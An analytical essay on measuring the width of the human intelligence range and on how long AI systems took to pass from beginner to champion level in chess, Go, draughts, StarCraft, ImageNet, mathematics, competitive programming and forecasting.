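"Seven times the odds" is meaningful only for one kind of question. The difficulties also come from people's answers, so a question that nobody solves has no definite difficulty, and the scale can't measure ability beyond about the level of the best test-taker.

### Grading questions by the share of humanity who can answer them

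Romero and colleagues make a more ambitious attempt. They propose a scale on which a question's level is −log *p*, where *p* is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly. Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's people, so they combined five collections of text-only questions.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
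| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Several samples, the earliest of about 97,000 people, mostly students and three-quarters of them in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly in middle age or older | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 |

They then gave language models each question, a description of the people who took the test and the share of them who answered correctly. The models had to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and language. In one PISA question, for example, pupils had to use a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his stride to work out how fast he walks if his stride is 0.80 metres. Only 19 per cent solved it. The question would be at level 0.72 if the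 same share of the world could solve it, and at level 1.02 if a model estimated that half that share could.

Romero and colleagues tested the method on an easier task with a known answer. They had five models predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one group, such as women or the pupils of one country. On ICAR, the models were off by three or four percentage points on average, while assuming that everyone did as well as the group would have been off by about seven. On TIMSS, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, and the same assumption by 13. The models also seem to have been worse at ranking the questions by difficulty than the group's unadjusted results. Their estimates had a correlation of between 0.53 and 0.71 with the true success rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted results.

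The models predicted difficulty much better for some countries than for others. In a set of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the models were essentially unable to predict which questions pupils there would find hard. Most people in the world have never taken any of these tests, so extrapolating to everyone must be harder still, and nobody can check the answers.

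Another weak point is the comparison between different abilities. A language model also rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each step up was meant to reduce the share of people who could succeed to a tenth, but a step up in the attention a question required divided that share by about 17, and a step up in spatial reasoning by only 1.3. Three steps would then mean a factor of about 5,000 for attention and 2 for spatial reasoning. Recalibration can correct for this on average, but some of the estimates rest on few hard questions.

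Even with perfect data, the scale would measure only how rare an ability is. One person in 44 can answer a level-1.6 question, the same share as have an IQ of 130 or more. If everyone on Earth were almost equally able, a tiny increase in difficulty would take a question from level 0, which everyone can answer, to level 10, which nobody can. The scale is a sensible way to report how an AI system compares with people, as its designers intended, but it can't show how widely human ability varies.

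### Whether minds fall on one line

Perhaps the search for an absolute scale is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There is no neutral way to decide how much each of the vast number of possible goals and environments should count. Two people can choose equally reasonable weights and calculate very different overall scores.

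Suppose a person scores 60 at both conversation and arithmetic, while a machine scores 40 at conversation and 100 at arithmetic. The machine has the higher average, 70 to 60, if the two count equally, but the person does, 60 to 55, if conversation counts three times as much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have very uneven abilities like these, with superhuman results in some areas and silly mistakes in others. They also point out that seeing, grasping objects and understanding speech all require intelligence, but that it isn't clear whether these are part of the same ability as skills such as solving verbal puzzles.

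The objection is weaker for comparisons between people. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score can summarise a person fairly well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in thinking that human abilities correlate poorly. Even if human abilities do correlate, the same need not be true of machines. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests without the other abilities that people with such scores usually have.

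The choice of weights also doesn't matter if one mind is better at everything. A machine that scored 90 at conversation and 100 at arithmetic would beat the person above on any weighting. So the objection makes it hard to say how wide the human range is, or when AI enters it, but people could still recognise a system that is far above them at every task they care about.

### Papers, prizes and programs

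Unlike test scores, output at work has a true zero, so one person's output can be expressed as a multiple of another's. A scientist who publishes ten papers has published five times as many as one who publishes two. In a 1957 paper, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, counted publications in research laboratories. According to AI Impacts, he found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

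Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper requires several things to go right. A scientist has to find a good problem, work on it effectively, notice a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persevere with revisions. If output is the product of these eight factors, someone who is 50 per cent better at each of them will publish

1.5⁸ ≈ 26

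times as much. Even a 10 per cent advantage in each would double a scientist's output. Shockley later took up eugenics, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* finds the roots of those views in the same paper. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the advantages come from.

The model also predicts the shape of the distribution of output. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Output should therefore be log-normal, so most people produce a little and a few produce a great deal.

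In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) looked for such lopsided distributions among 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In their largest study, they counted the papers that 490,185 researchers published in leading journals of 54 fields over nine and a half years. In agriculture, a bell curve with the same average and spread would have included about 35 researchers with ten or more papers, but there were 460. Similarly, 64 people had more than ten Grammy nominations, compared with 5 under a bell curve, and 173 members of the US House of Representatives had served more than thirteen terms, compared with 13.

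O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that individual performance follows a power law, a distribution with even more extreme cases than the log-normal. Their evidence is rather weak, because they compared the power law only with the bell curve, which could not fit the data well. An author had to publish at least one paper to be in the study, yet the bell curve for agriculture would put about a third of authors below one paper and more than a fifth below zero. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), power laws and log-normal distributions are notoriously hard to tell apart, and the log-normal usually seems to fit better.

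It is also unclear whether these counts measure performance. In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argue that the extreme results may come from the choice of measures. They think a proper measure should reflect what workers do and combine many behaviours. A Grammy nomination depends on other people's votes, and a count of nominees leaves out every musician who was never nominated.

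How much people differ in performance depends heavily on the field. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of the evidence, found that the top 1 per cent of people account for anything from 4 per cent to more than 80 per cent of a field's total output, or from four times to more than eighty times the average per person. Citations, the value of start-ups and sales of books and music all have heavy tails, meaning that extreme cases are common. Performance in less complex jobs is much closer to a bell curve.

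Software developers often say that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others. AI Impacts mentions the claim but calls it debated. Programmers do different work, and nobody agrees on a unit for it. The gap between the best and the worst also depends on how many people one tests, so the claim could be true of a large group of programmers and false of a small one from the same profession. Suppose that programmers' output is log-normal and that someone one standard deviation above the middle produces about 1.65 times as much as a typical programmer. The best of ten programmers will then usually produce about five times as much as the worst. The ratio will be about twelve among a hundred programmers and about twenty-six among a thousand.

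### Ability, practice and luck

Shockley's model suggests how much general ability could matter. Suppose one scientist in six is at least 50 per cent better than the typical scientist at any given factor. If the eight factors are independent, hardly anyone will be that good at all of them, and the top sixth of scientists will each produce at least three times as much as the typical one. If a single underlying ability determines all eight, the same people will be that good at all of them, and the top sixth will each produce at least 25 times as much. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since writing well and persevering with revisions probably depend partly on things other than intelligence.

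Practice explains a lot of the variation in some fields. Most chess players rated 800 have never studied the game seriously, while every world champion has studied it for years. AI Impacts describes another large gap, in a year when a third of entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition scored zero and someone scored 100. But it acknowledges that nobody knows how far such gaps come from general ability, learning, traits such as determination, or unrelated skills.

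Of the 25,006 agricultural authors, 460 published ten or more papers. If all the authors had been equally productive and their papers had arrived at random, the expected number would be about 0.1. If each paper had made the next more likely, so that an author with four papers was four times as likely to publish another as an author with one, the expected number would be about 30. Luck would have produced far fewer than 460, so something lasting must have set the prolific authors apart.

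The differences in output need not have come from ability. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author of a paper full credit, which favours the head of a big laboratory whose name goes on all its papers. Their study also included people who published once and then left research. Other kinds of luck, such as a good first job, can also have lasting effects.

Output is therefore a poor measure of the range of human ability. A twenty-sixfold difference in papers could come from a 50 per cent advantage in each of eight skills, or from a small advantage in ability combined with a very good position. Wechsler's ratios couldn't prove that small differences in capacity lead to large differences in results, but he may have been right, and the heavy tails in output are not evidence against him.

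### How similar brains can perform so differently

Yudkowsky put Einstein next to the village idiot on a scale of intelligence because their brains have almost the same design. This suggests that an AI system should need only a small improvement to get from one level to the other. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this reasoning because a genius may have a better copy of the same design.

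Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, because the car already has nearly all of a fast one's design. Getting from the first cars to that design took about two centuries. An inventor whose own car lacks it may therefore take a long time to overtake the faster rocket cars, even if the inventor's car is almost as fast as the slowest one and the rocket cars are all so similar.

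The biological version of a broken fuel tank is a harmful mutation. Every child is born with a few new ones, and natural selection slowly removes them, because people who carry more of them have slightly fewer surviving children. Suppose that each child has two new mutations that slightly impair the brain, and that each such mutation reduces the number of surviving children by half a per cent. The total stops rising when selection removes as many as arrive:

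average number per person × 0.005 = 2

That gives an average of 400 faults per person. If people inherit these faults at random, the standard deviation will be about 20 (the square root of 400), so some people will have 350 faults and others 450. The figures are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so people would vary in intelligence even if improving on the brain were nearly impossible.

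AI Impacts makes the same point about machines in general. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but adding a random part rarely makes it better. A brain-dead person is an extreme case, because their brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy one. AI passed the level of a brain-dead person long ago, and nobody concluded that it must soon reach the level of a living one. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in what matters.

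The argument shows only that the similarity of human brains is weak evidence about AI, not that crossing the human range takes a lot of work. Grace allows that the conclusion would change if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the effort of designing a small improvement. The argument also depends on whether mutations cause much of the variation, and they can't explain the part that comes from schooling or practice.

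Alexander was not satisfied with mutations as an explanation either. Chess programs had taken decades to improve from the level of bad human players to that of good ones, and he wanted to know how the human range could be so wide when the gap between a mouse and an average person seems so much wider. He tries several other explanations in his Slate Star Codex essay.

One explanation is that the brain is a special-purpose machine that most people cannot apply to tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it performs a few operations per second. Perhaps a bad chess player uses the brain in the same roundabout way, and a master has found a way to use more of it directly. This might explain chess and mental arithmetic, but Alexander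 thought it did not explain driving, which depends on sight and movement. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers.

Another explanation is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall results happen to fall within the human range. Alexander found it suspicious that this should happen so often. A reader offered the good answer that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like spreadsheet calculations.

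The explanation Alexander took most seriously was that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is far above the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. A machine that improved at a constant rate and took five years to match a chimpanzee would need another 45 to match Einstein.

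His evidence for this was brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450, while a chimpanzee's brain is between 275 and 500. The smallest brain in the sample was therefore about as far in volume from the largest as from a chimpanzee's. This is weak evidence, as Alexander knew, because brain size predicts intelligence only loosely. The comparison also depends on subtracting volumes rather than dividing them. The largest brain in the sample was 1.4 times the size of the smallest, but the smallest was more than twice the size of the largest chimpanzee brain.

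### The effort of building something better

If Grace is right, we can't estimate from human brains how much effort it would take to get an AI system from the level of an average person to Einstein's, because engineers don't start with an Einstein-level system that has a few faults to repair. But her distinction between a better copy and a better design fits present-day AI less well than it fits cars. When one of her readers suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of the same design, Grace replied that this would be strange, because the best AI system is by definition the best that anyone has managed to build. Since then, AI companies have made much of their progress by training larger versions of similar designs on more data, which is closer to what the reader had in mind.

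The mutation argument also suggests that ability could go far beyond the human range. In the invented example, the luckiest of 8 billion people would still carry about 280 faults, 70 per cent of the average. If each fault does the same amount of harm, someone with none would be more than twice as far above the best living person as that person is above the average. Hsu's figure of a hundred standard deviations comes from similar reasoning. Tossing 10,000 coins gives 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so 10,000 heads would be a hundred standard deviations above average.

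But the effects of genes may not keep adding up so far outside the observed range. Removing one fault might make little difference once the others are gone, because something else could then limit ability. The calculation suggests that a human brain could be better than that of anyone alive, but it doesn't show how much better.

Alexander drew a more worrying conclusion from the idea that the human range is enormous. AI would take a long time to cross such a range at a steady pace. But evolution would also have produced the whole range, starting from something like a chimpanzee, in a very short time by its standards, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. In 2017 he thought that AI didn't look like this, because each better chess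 program or self-driving car took so much work. The comparison looks better now that larger models have brought large gains, though the computer hardware needed to make them larger has been expensive.

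## How long AI systems took to pass from beginner to champion

Comparing people's brains tells us little about how much work it takes to get from the bottom of the human range of ability to the top, because harmful mutations would make people differ in ability however much work that takes. The history of AI is more direct evidence, because programs have gone from beginner level to roughly the level of the best human on several tasks, and we have records of how long they took.

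### Five tasks

Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time at 49 years, from 1957, when the first complete chess program had an Elo rating of about 800, the same as a human beginner, to 2006, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2,902. The highest human rating by then was Garry Kasparov's 2,851, and the record has since risen only to Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The start date is less certain than the end date because it comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source. Another unsourced diagram shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range.

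Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could establish only that they were better than human beginners by 1987. She took 2017 as the year they passed the best human player, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. Three games are weak evidence of who is stronger, but in October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke, or odds of about eight to one. If odds multiply as they do in the Elo system, the newer version would have been the favourite against Ke as long as the older one could beat him in more than 11 per cent of games.

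AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to about 1956, when IBM showed Arthur Samuel's program to its shareholders. The demonstration reportedly raised IBM's share price by fifteen points, which is part of the evidence that the program played well. By 1962 it had beaten a strong local player, so it was certainly past the beginner stage. The paper dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer.

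*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a period of about 20 years, from 1998 to 2018. It starts when the video game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs thought a program could have beaten a new player from the beginning. It ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional known as MaNa, though they played the sequel, StarCraft II, rather than the 1998 game. The page's table labels AlphaStar's level "superhuman", but the text describes it only as a high professional level. Even that depends on whether a program may give commands faster than a person can, and Scientific American reported critics' complaints that the matches weren't a fair fight. A later version reached the game's top league, but between 50 and 100 people could still beat it, according to HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster*.

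The last task is recognising photographs from a collection called ImageNet. A person or program picks five of a thousand categories for each picture, and is marked correct if one of the five is right. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without training got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. The program AlexNet beat that median in 2012. For the top of the human range, AI Impacts used the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred pictures. That person got 94.9 per cent right, and a program reached 95.5 per cent in 2015.

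| Task | Beginner milestone | Top milestone | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to top | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 800 (1957) | Highest human rating (2006) | About 0 | About 49 | AI Impacts |
| Go | Human beginner (before 1987) | Top-ranked player (2017) | Under 19 | Over 30 | Grace |
| Draughts | Human beginner (about 1956) | World champion (1994) | About 4 | About 38 | AI Impacts |
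| StarCraft | Recent learner (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 0 | About 21 | Korzekwa |
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people (2012) | Better of two trained annotators (2015) | Over 14 | 3 | AI Impacts |

### How the milestones change the answer

AI Impacts dates computers overtaking humans at chess to 2006, which means they took 49 years to go from beginner to champion. Many people would choose 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which would make it 40 years. AI Impacts rejects that date because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating. This is fair, but 2006 may be too late, because it comes from a Swedish rating list of programs that run on ordinary computers, and Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2005, but it uses the same list.

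The choice of beginner matters much more for ImageNet. The worst of the five untrained people was wrong 26 per cent of the time, and the best program had already matched that in 2011. The best of the five was wrong 11 per cent of the time, which no program matched until 2013 or 2014. So passing from beginner to champion took four years if the worst tester counts as the beginner, and one or two if the best does.

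*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, uses different thresholds for the same contest. It defines a beginner as making about twice as many mistakes as the trained annotator, and a superhuman program as making about half as many. By these definitions, AI took four years to pass from beginner to superhuman, from 2013 to 2017. The project treats the annotator as average, while AI Impacts puts the same annotator at the top of the human range.

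The same project found that programs for limit hold 'em, a form of poker, took 18 years to get from better than average, in 1997, to superhuman, in 2015. But the 2015 program, Cepheus, was practically unbeatable, a much higher standard than being better than the best person. An earlier program, Polaris, beat a team of six professionals about ten years after programs passed the average player. The project couldn't determine when programs reached beginner level, because programmers had nearly always tested them against professionals or other programs.

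Progress can also look faster than it was if it is measured from a level well above beginner. AI Impacts found that computers took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. It guessed that going from beginner to that level would have taken at least a decade.

Something similar probably explains part of the difference between ImageNet and chess. Millions of people play chess, and the best have studied it for most of their lives. Nobody competes at ImageNet, so the top of the human range is the better of two people who had practised for a while. The researchers behind one of the 2015 programs said that most human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or not knowing that a category existed. Someone who spent ten years on the task would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. Programs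 therefore took three years to get from the level of people who had never tried the task to the level of people who had practised a little, and they would cross that part of the range quickly in chess too.

### Language models

Language models have gone through the human range in mathematics much faster than programs did in board games. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best model they tested solved 6.9 per cent. They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and did calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, three others solved 13 to 15, and the best two solved 18 each. One of the two had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world competition for school pupils.

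Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to match even the student who disliked mathematics. That is more than 10²³ times as many as the largest model they tested had. They concluded that progress would need new methods, not just larger models.

A little over four years later, in July 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's olympiad. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet or other tools, and proofs written in ordinary language. OpenAI also said the method was not specific to the task.

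Gold-medal performance is still far below the level of the best living mathematician, since the contestants are at school and about one in twelve of them wins gold. But in 2026, AI systems answered research questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer. AI systems therefore took about five years to go from well below the student who disliked mathematics to results that no mathematician had achieved. The models of 2021 may already have been within the human range, because many adults would solve almost none of the competition problems, so the starting date could be earlier.

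Programming contests have a scale more like that of chess. The website Codeforces gives its contestants Elo-type ratings. According to *CodeElo* (2025), about half of contestants were rated below 1,080 in November 2024, and a tenth were above 1,600. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) puts language models on the same scale. In Division 2 contests, which are of medium difficulty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had a rating of 593, better than only about 18 per cent of contestants. OpenAI's o4-mini, released ten months later, had a rating of 2,174 on its highest setting, better than at least 93 per cent.

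This is a gain of nearly 1,600 points in less than a year. According to *A closer look at chess scalings*, the best chess program on its list had a rating of 1,631 in 1984, and chess programs on ordinary computers took about 22 years to gain 1,270 points from there. The comparison is rough because the two groups of human players are different. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 would rank among the best human contestants in the world, but the very best people still solved more problems then.

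Language models took about five years in mathematics, compared with over 30 for Go and 49 for chess. This doesn't necessarily mean that the range is narrower in mathematics, because the amount of work involved may not have fallen. Samuel wrote his draughts program more or less alone, but by 2025 AI companies were spending many billions of dollars a year on language models.

### Yudkowsky's concession

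In 2025, someone wrote on Twitter that the main lesson of the last few years was that Yudkowsky's diagram, which shows a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, and partly blamed "youthful idealism". But he said the gap made up less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He also said he had won a bet on the matter.

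The bet seems to be the one in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's predictions in early 2022. Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. This is to Yudkowsky's credit, but it doesn't vindicate the diagram, because both men thought gold was unlikely and Christiano had warned in advance that they wouldn't learn much about "deep facts about intelligence" from the result.

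Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years, which would mean AI reached the village idiot's level in around 2020. If it got there only in 2024, it had been past that level for about a year when Yudkowsky wrote. Either way, the percentage is a minimum, because AI had not yet reached Einstein's level.

For ImageNet, the share of time spent inside the human range is less than a fifth, which is still much smaller than in the board games. Chess programs spent practically all of their first 49 years inside that range, draughts programs about nine-tenths of the time up to 1994, and Go programs more than 60 per cent of the time up to 2017. But the board games are a poor test of the diagram, which also includes the mouse and the chimpanzee, because a program that knows the rules of chess is already close to a human beginner and has almost nothing below the human range to cross. A machine that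 is to match a person's general intelligence has to start much lower.

### Was the diagram wrong?

People who think five years is slow are usually comparing it with how fast they once expected AI to advance. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a jump to far beyond human ability that would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Scott Alexander once illustrated the idea with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started to build a ring around the sun by 1 February.

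However, Yudkowsky expected the jump to come from an AI that improved itself, while human researchers did most of the work of improving the models of 2020 to 2025. AI Impacts similarly says that past crossing times are a worse guide if future progress happens in a very different way, though the width of the human range compared with the range below it should still be informative.

Another view is that the diagram was never about time. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky measured distance "in the space of brain designs", and his main point was how much room there was to the right of Einstein. One critic, who had called the diagram an obvious mistake, withdrew the criticism for this reason. Yudkowsky replied that the critic didn't need to, because he really had been wrong about how long it would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. Both of them can be right.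 The claim about time has held up badly, but nothing that happens between the village idiot and Einstein is evidence for or against the claim about the room above Einstein.

The claim about design has some support. Like the two brains in Yudkowsky's comparison, the best language models and mediocre ones have broadly similar designs and differ in training, size and many small refinements. But if those refinements take thousands of engineers several years, similar designs don't tell us how much effort it takes to turn a mediocre model into one of the best.

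A different explanation is that language models improve slowly in this part of the range because they learn by imitating people. Ordinary human writing is plentiful and easy to collect, so a model that learns to imitate it quickly reaches roughly an ordinary human level. There is far less writing by geniuses, and much of what made them geniuses was never written down. On this view, easily collected training data runs out within the human range, and an AI that learned in another way would not slow down there.

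In Go, the version of AlphaGo that won 89 games out of 100 had learned only by playing against itself. It began with random moves and passed every human player within weeks, without slowing down noticeably at the human level. But researchers needed decades to find a method that could do this, and the table counts those decades. The chess programs that took 49 years relied mostly on searching through possible moves rather than on copying human games, so imitation can't be the only reason that crossings are slow. Some people also doubt that language models slowed down at all, since the length of the tasks they can complete kept growing at least as fast after companies stopped relying mainly on larger amounts of text.

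The last possibility is that nobody can say when AI reached the level of the village idiot, because its skills are so uneven. The Codeforces ratings show this unevenness even within competitive programming. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was rated 1,522 in the fairly easy Division 3 contests, better than about 87 per cent of human contestants. In the hardest contests, which combine Divisions 1 and 2, it was rated 1,055, slightly below the middle of the field. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes such drops to problems that need an original observation, whereas the easier contests mostly test knowledge and logic.

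This objection seems right about general intelligence, where the starting date could be 2020, 2024 or later depending on which skills one counts. If the test is whether an AI can do a whole job without help as well as the worst person who holds it, the crossing had not begun for some jobs in 2025. The objection matters much less for single tasks with a score, such as chess, and the long crossing times come from those tasks.

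### What a crossing time measures

At best, the time AI systems took to pass from beginner to champion measures how wide the human range is in terms of the effort needed to build a machine that crosses it. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on the units of a test.

But the number of years is only a rough measure of effort, and part of the effort came from people who weren't working on the task. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared old and new versions of the chess program Stockfish on faster and slower settings. It estimated that better hardware accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of chess programs' recent gains, and better software for the rest. Chess programmers used the faster chips but didn't have to design them. If computers had improved half as quickly, chess programs would have taken longer to pass from beginner to champion, even against the same human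 players.

A crossing time also can't show how far AI can surpass the best human. Draughts took about 38 years and chess about 49, which are similar times given how uncertain the dates are. In 2007, thirteen years after Chinook's match with Tinsley, researchers proved that either side can force a draw in draughts, so no program will ever beat a perfect opponent. In chess, the top program was rated 3,558 fourteen years after Rybka passed the best human. That Elo rating made it a favourite over Rybka at odds of more than forty to one, and AI Impacts knew of no particular limit to how much further programs could improve.

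## Whether progress stops at the level of the best humans

AI systems are far better than the best people at some tasks, mostly ones where a computer can check the answer. In 2026, they roughly matched a team of professional forecasters. They usually still do worse than a competent employee at open-ended work, which only an expert can grade. A ceiling near the human level might explain the results in forecasting and open-ended work, but another possible explanation is that AI companies can train systems much more easily on tasks with clear right answers.

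### Chess and mathematics

If chess ratings for programs and people are comparable, the top program of 2020 would be about a 49-to-one favourite against Magnus Carlsen at his best. Genewein and colleagues point out that examining every possible game takes too much computation long before a program reaches that level, so a strong program has to estimate which moves are worth examining.

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, an AI model had helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which Noah Smith describes on Noahpinion as 87 years old. In November, AI systems wrote proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and AI helped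 prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

The Jacobian conjecture is a good case for asking whether such results come from deeper thought or more searching. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Finding one map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture.

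The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. A rough calculation supports this. Three polynomials in three variables, with no term above the fourth degree, have a total of 105 coefficients. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁰ maps to try. A computer that tested a billion billion maps per second would need more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe to test them all.

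So the AI must have had a good sense of where to look, but not necessarily a better one than a mathematician's. Suppose every serious attempt at a famous problem, by a person or an AI, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A mathematician who makes 20 attempts in a career has a 2 per cent chance of solving the problem, while an AI system that makes 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. AI companies do work on this scale. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer could check.

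Smith takes the results as a sign that people have invented machines smarter than themselves. He also expects mathematicians to remain useful for understanding the proofs and choosing the problems, and reports that Tao used AI to help him understand the Jacobian result. Human ability is not a ceiling on what machines can achieve in mathematics, whether or not they think more deeply than people. But mathematics may be unusual. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that mathematics and coding are easy for machines because they can check their answers, and that most of what matters in the world is too complex for reasoning to get far without new facts.

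### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They thought few real-world tasks were like chess, where human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better. In many other tasks, they expected irreducible error to be high and people to be close to the limit already. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

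The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that comes close to testing this, although its questions are not all about geopolitics. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *q* is the probability that the professionals gave to it. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for six seasons.

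| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82 per cent as much probability as the professionals did. By summer 2026 this had risen to 99.7 per cent. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equal, because Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points, so either team could have been six points better.

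Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every individual bot. When Wilson ranked everyone together, professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.

The bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that a bot led on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second when the cup ended in September. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thought they were close. The cup is a weaker test than the contest against professionals because most of its entrants are amateurs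 and some answer only a few questions.

Other evidence of AI forecasting skill has similar problems. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the test's questions are unlike those decision-makers struggle with. One example is whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster can estimate using a sports database. Forecasters have much less data on an unprecedented diplomatic crisis, so AI systems that match skilled humans on football questions may not match them there.

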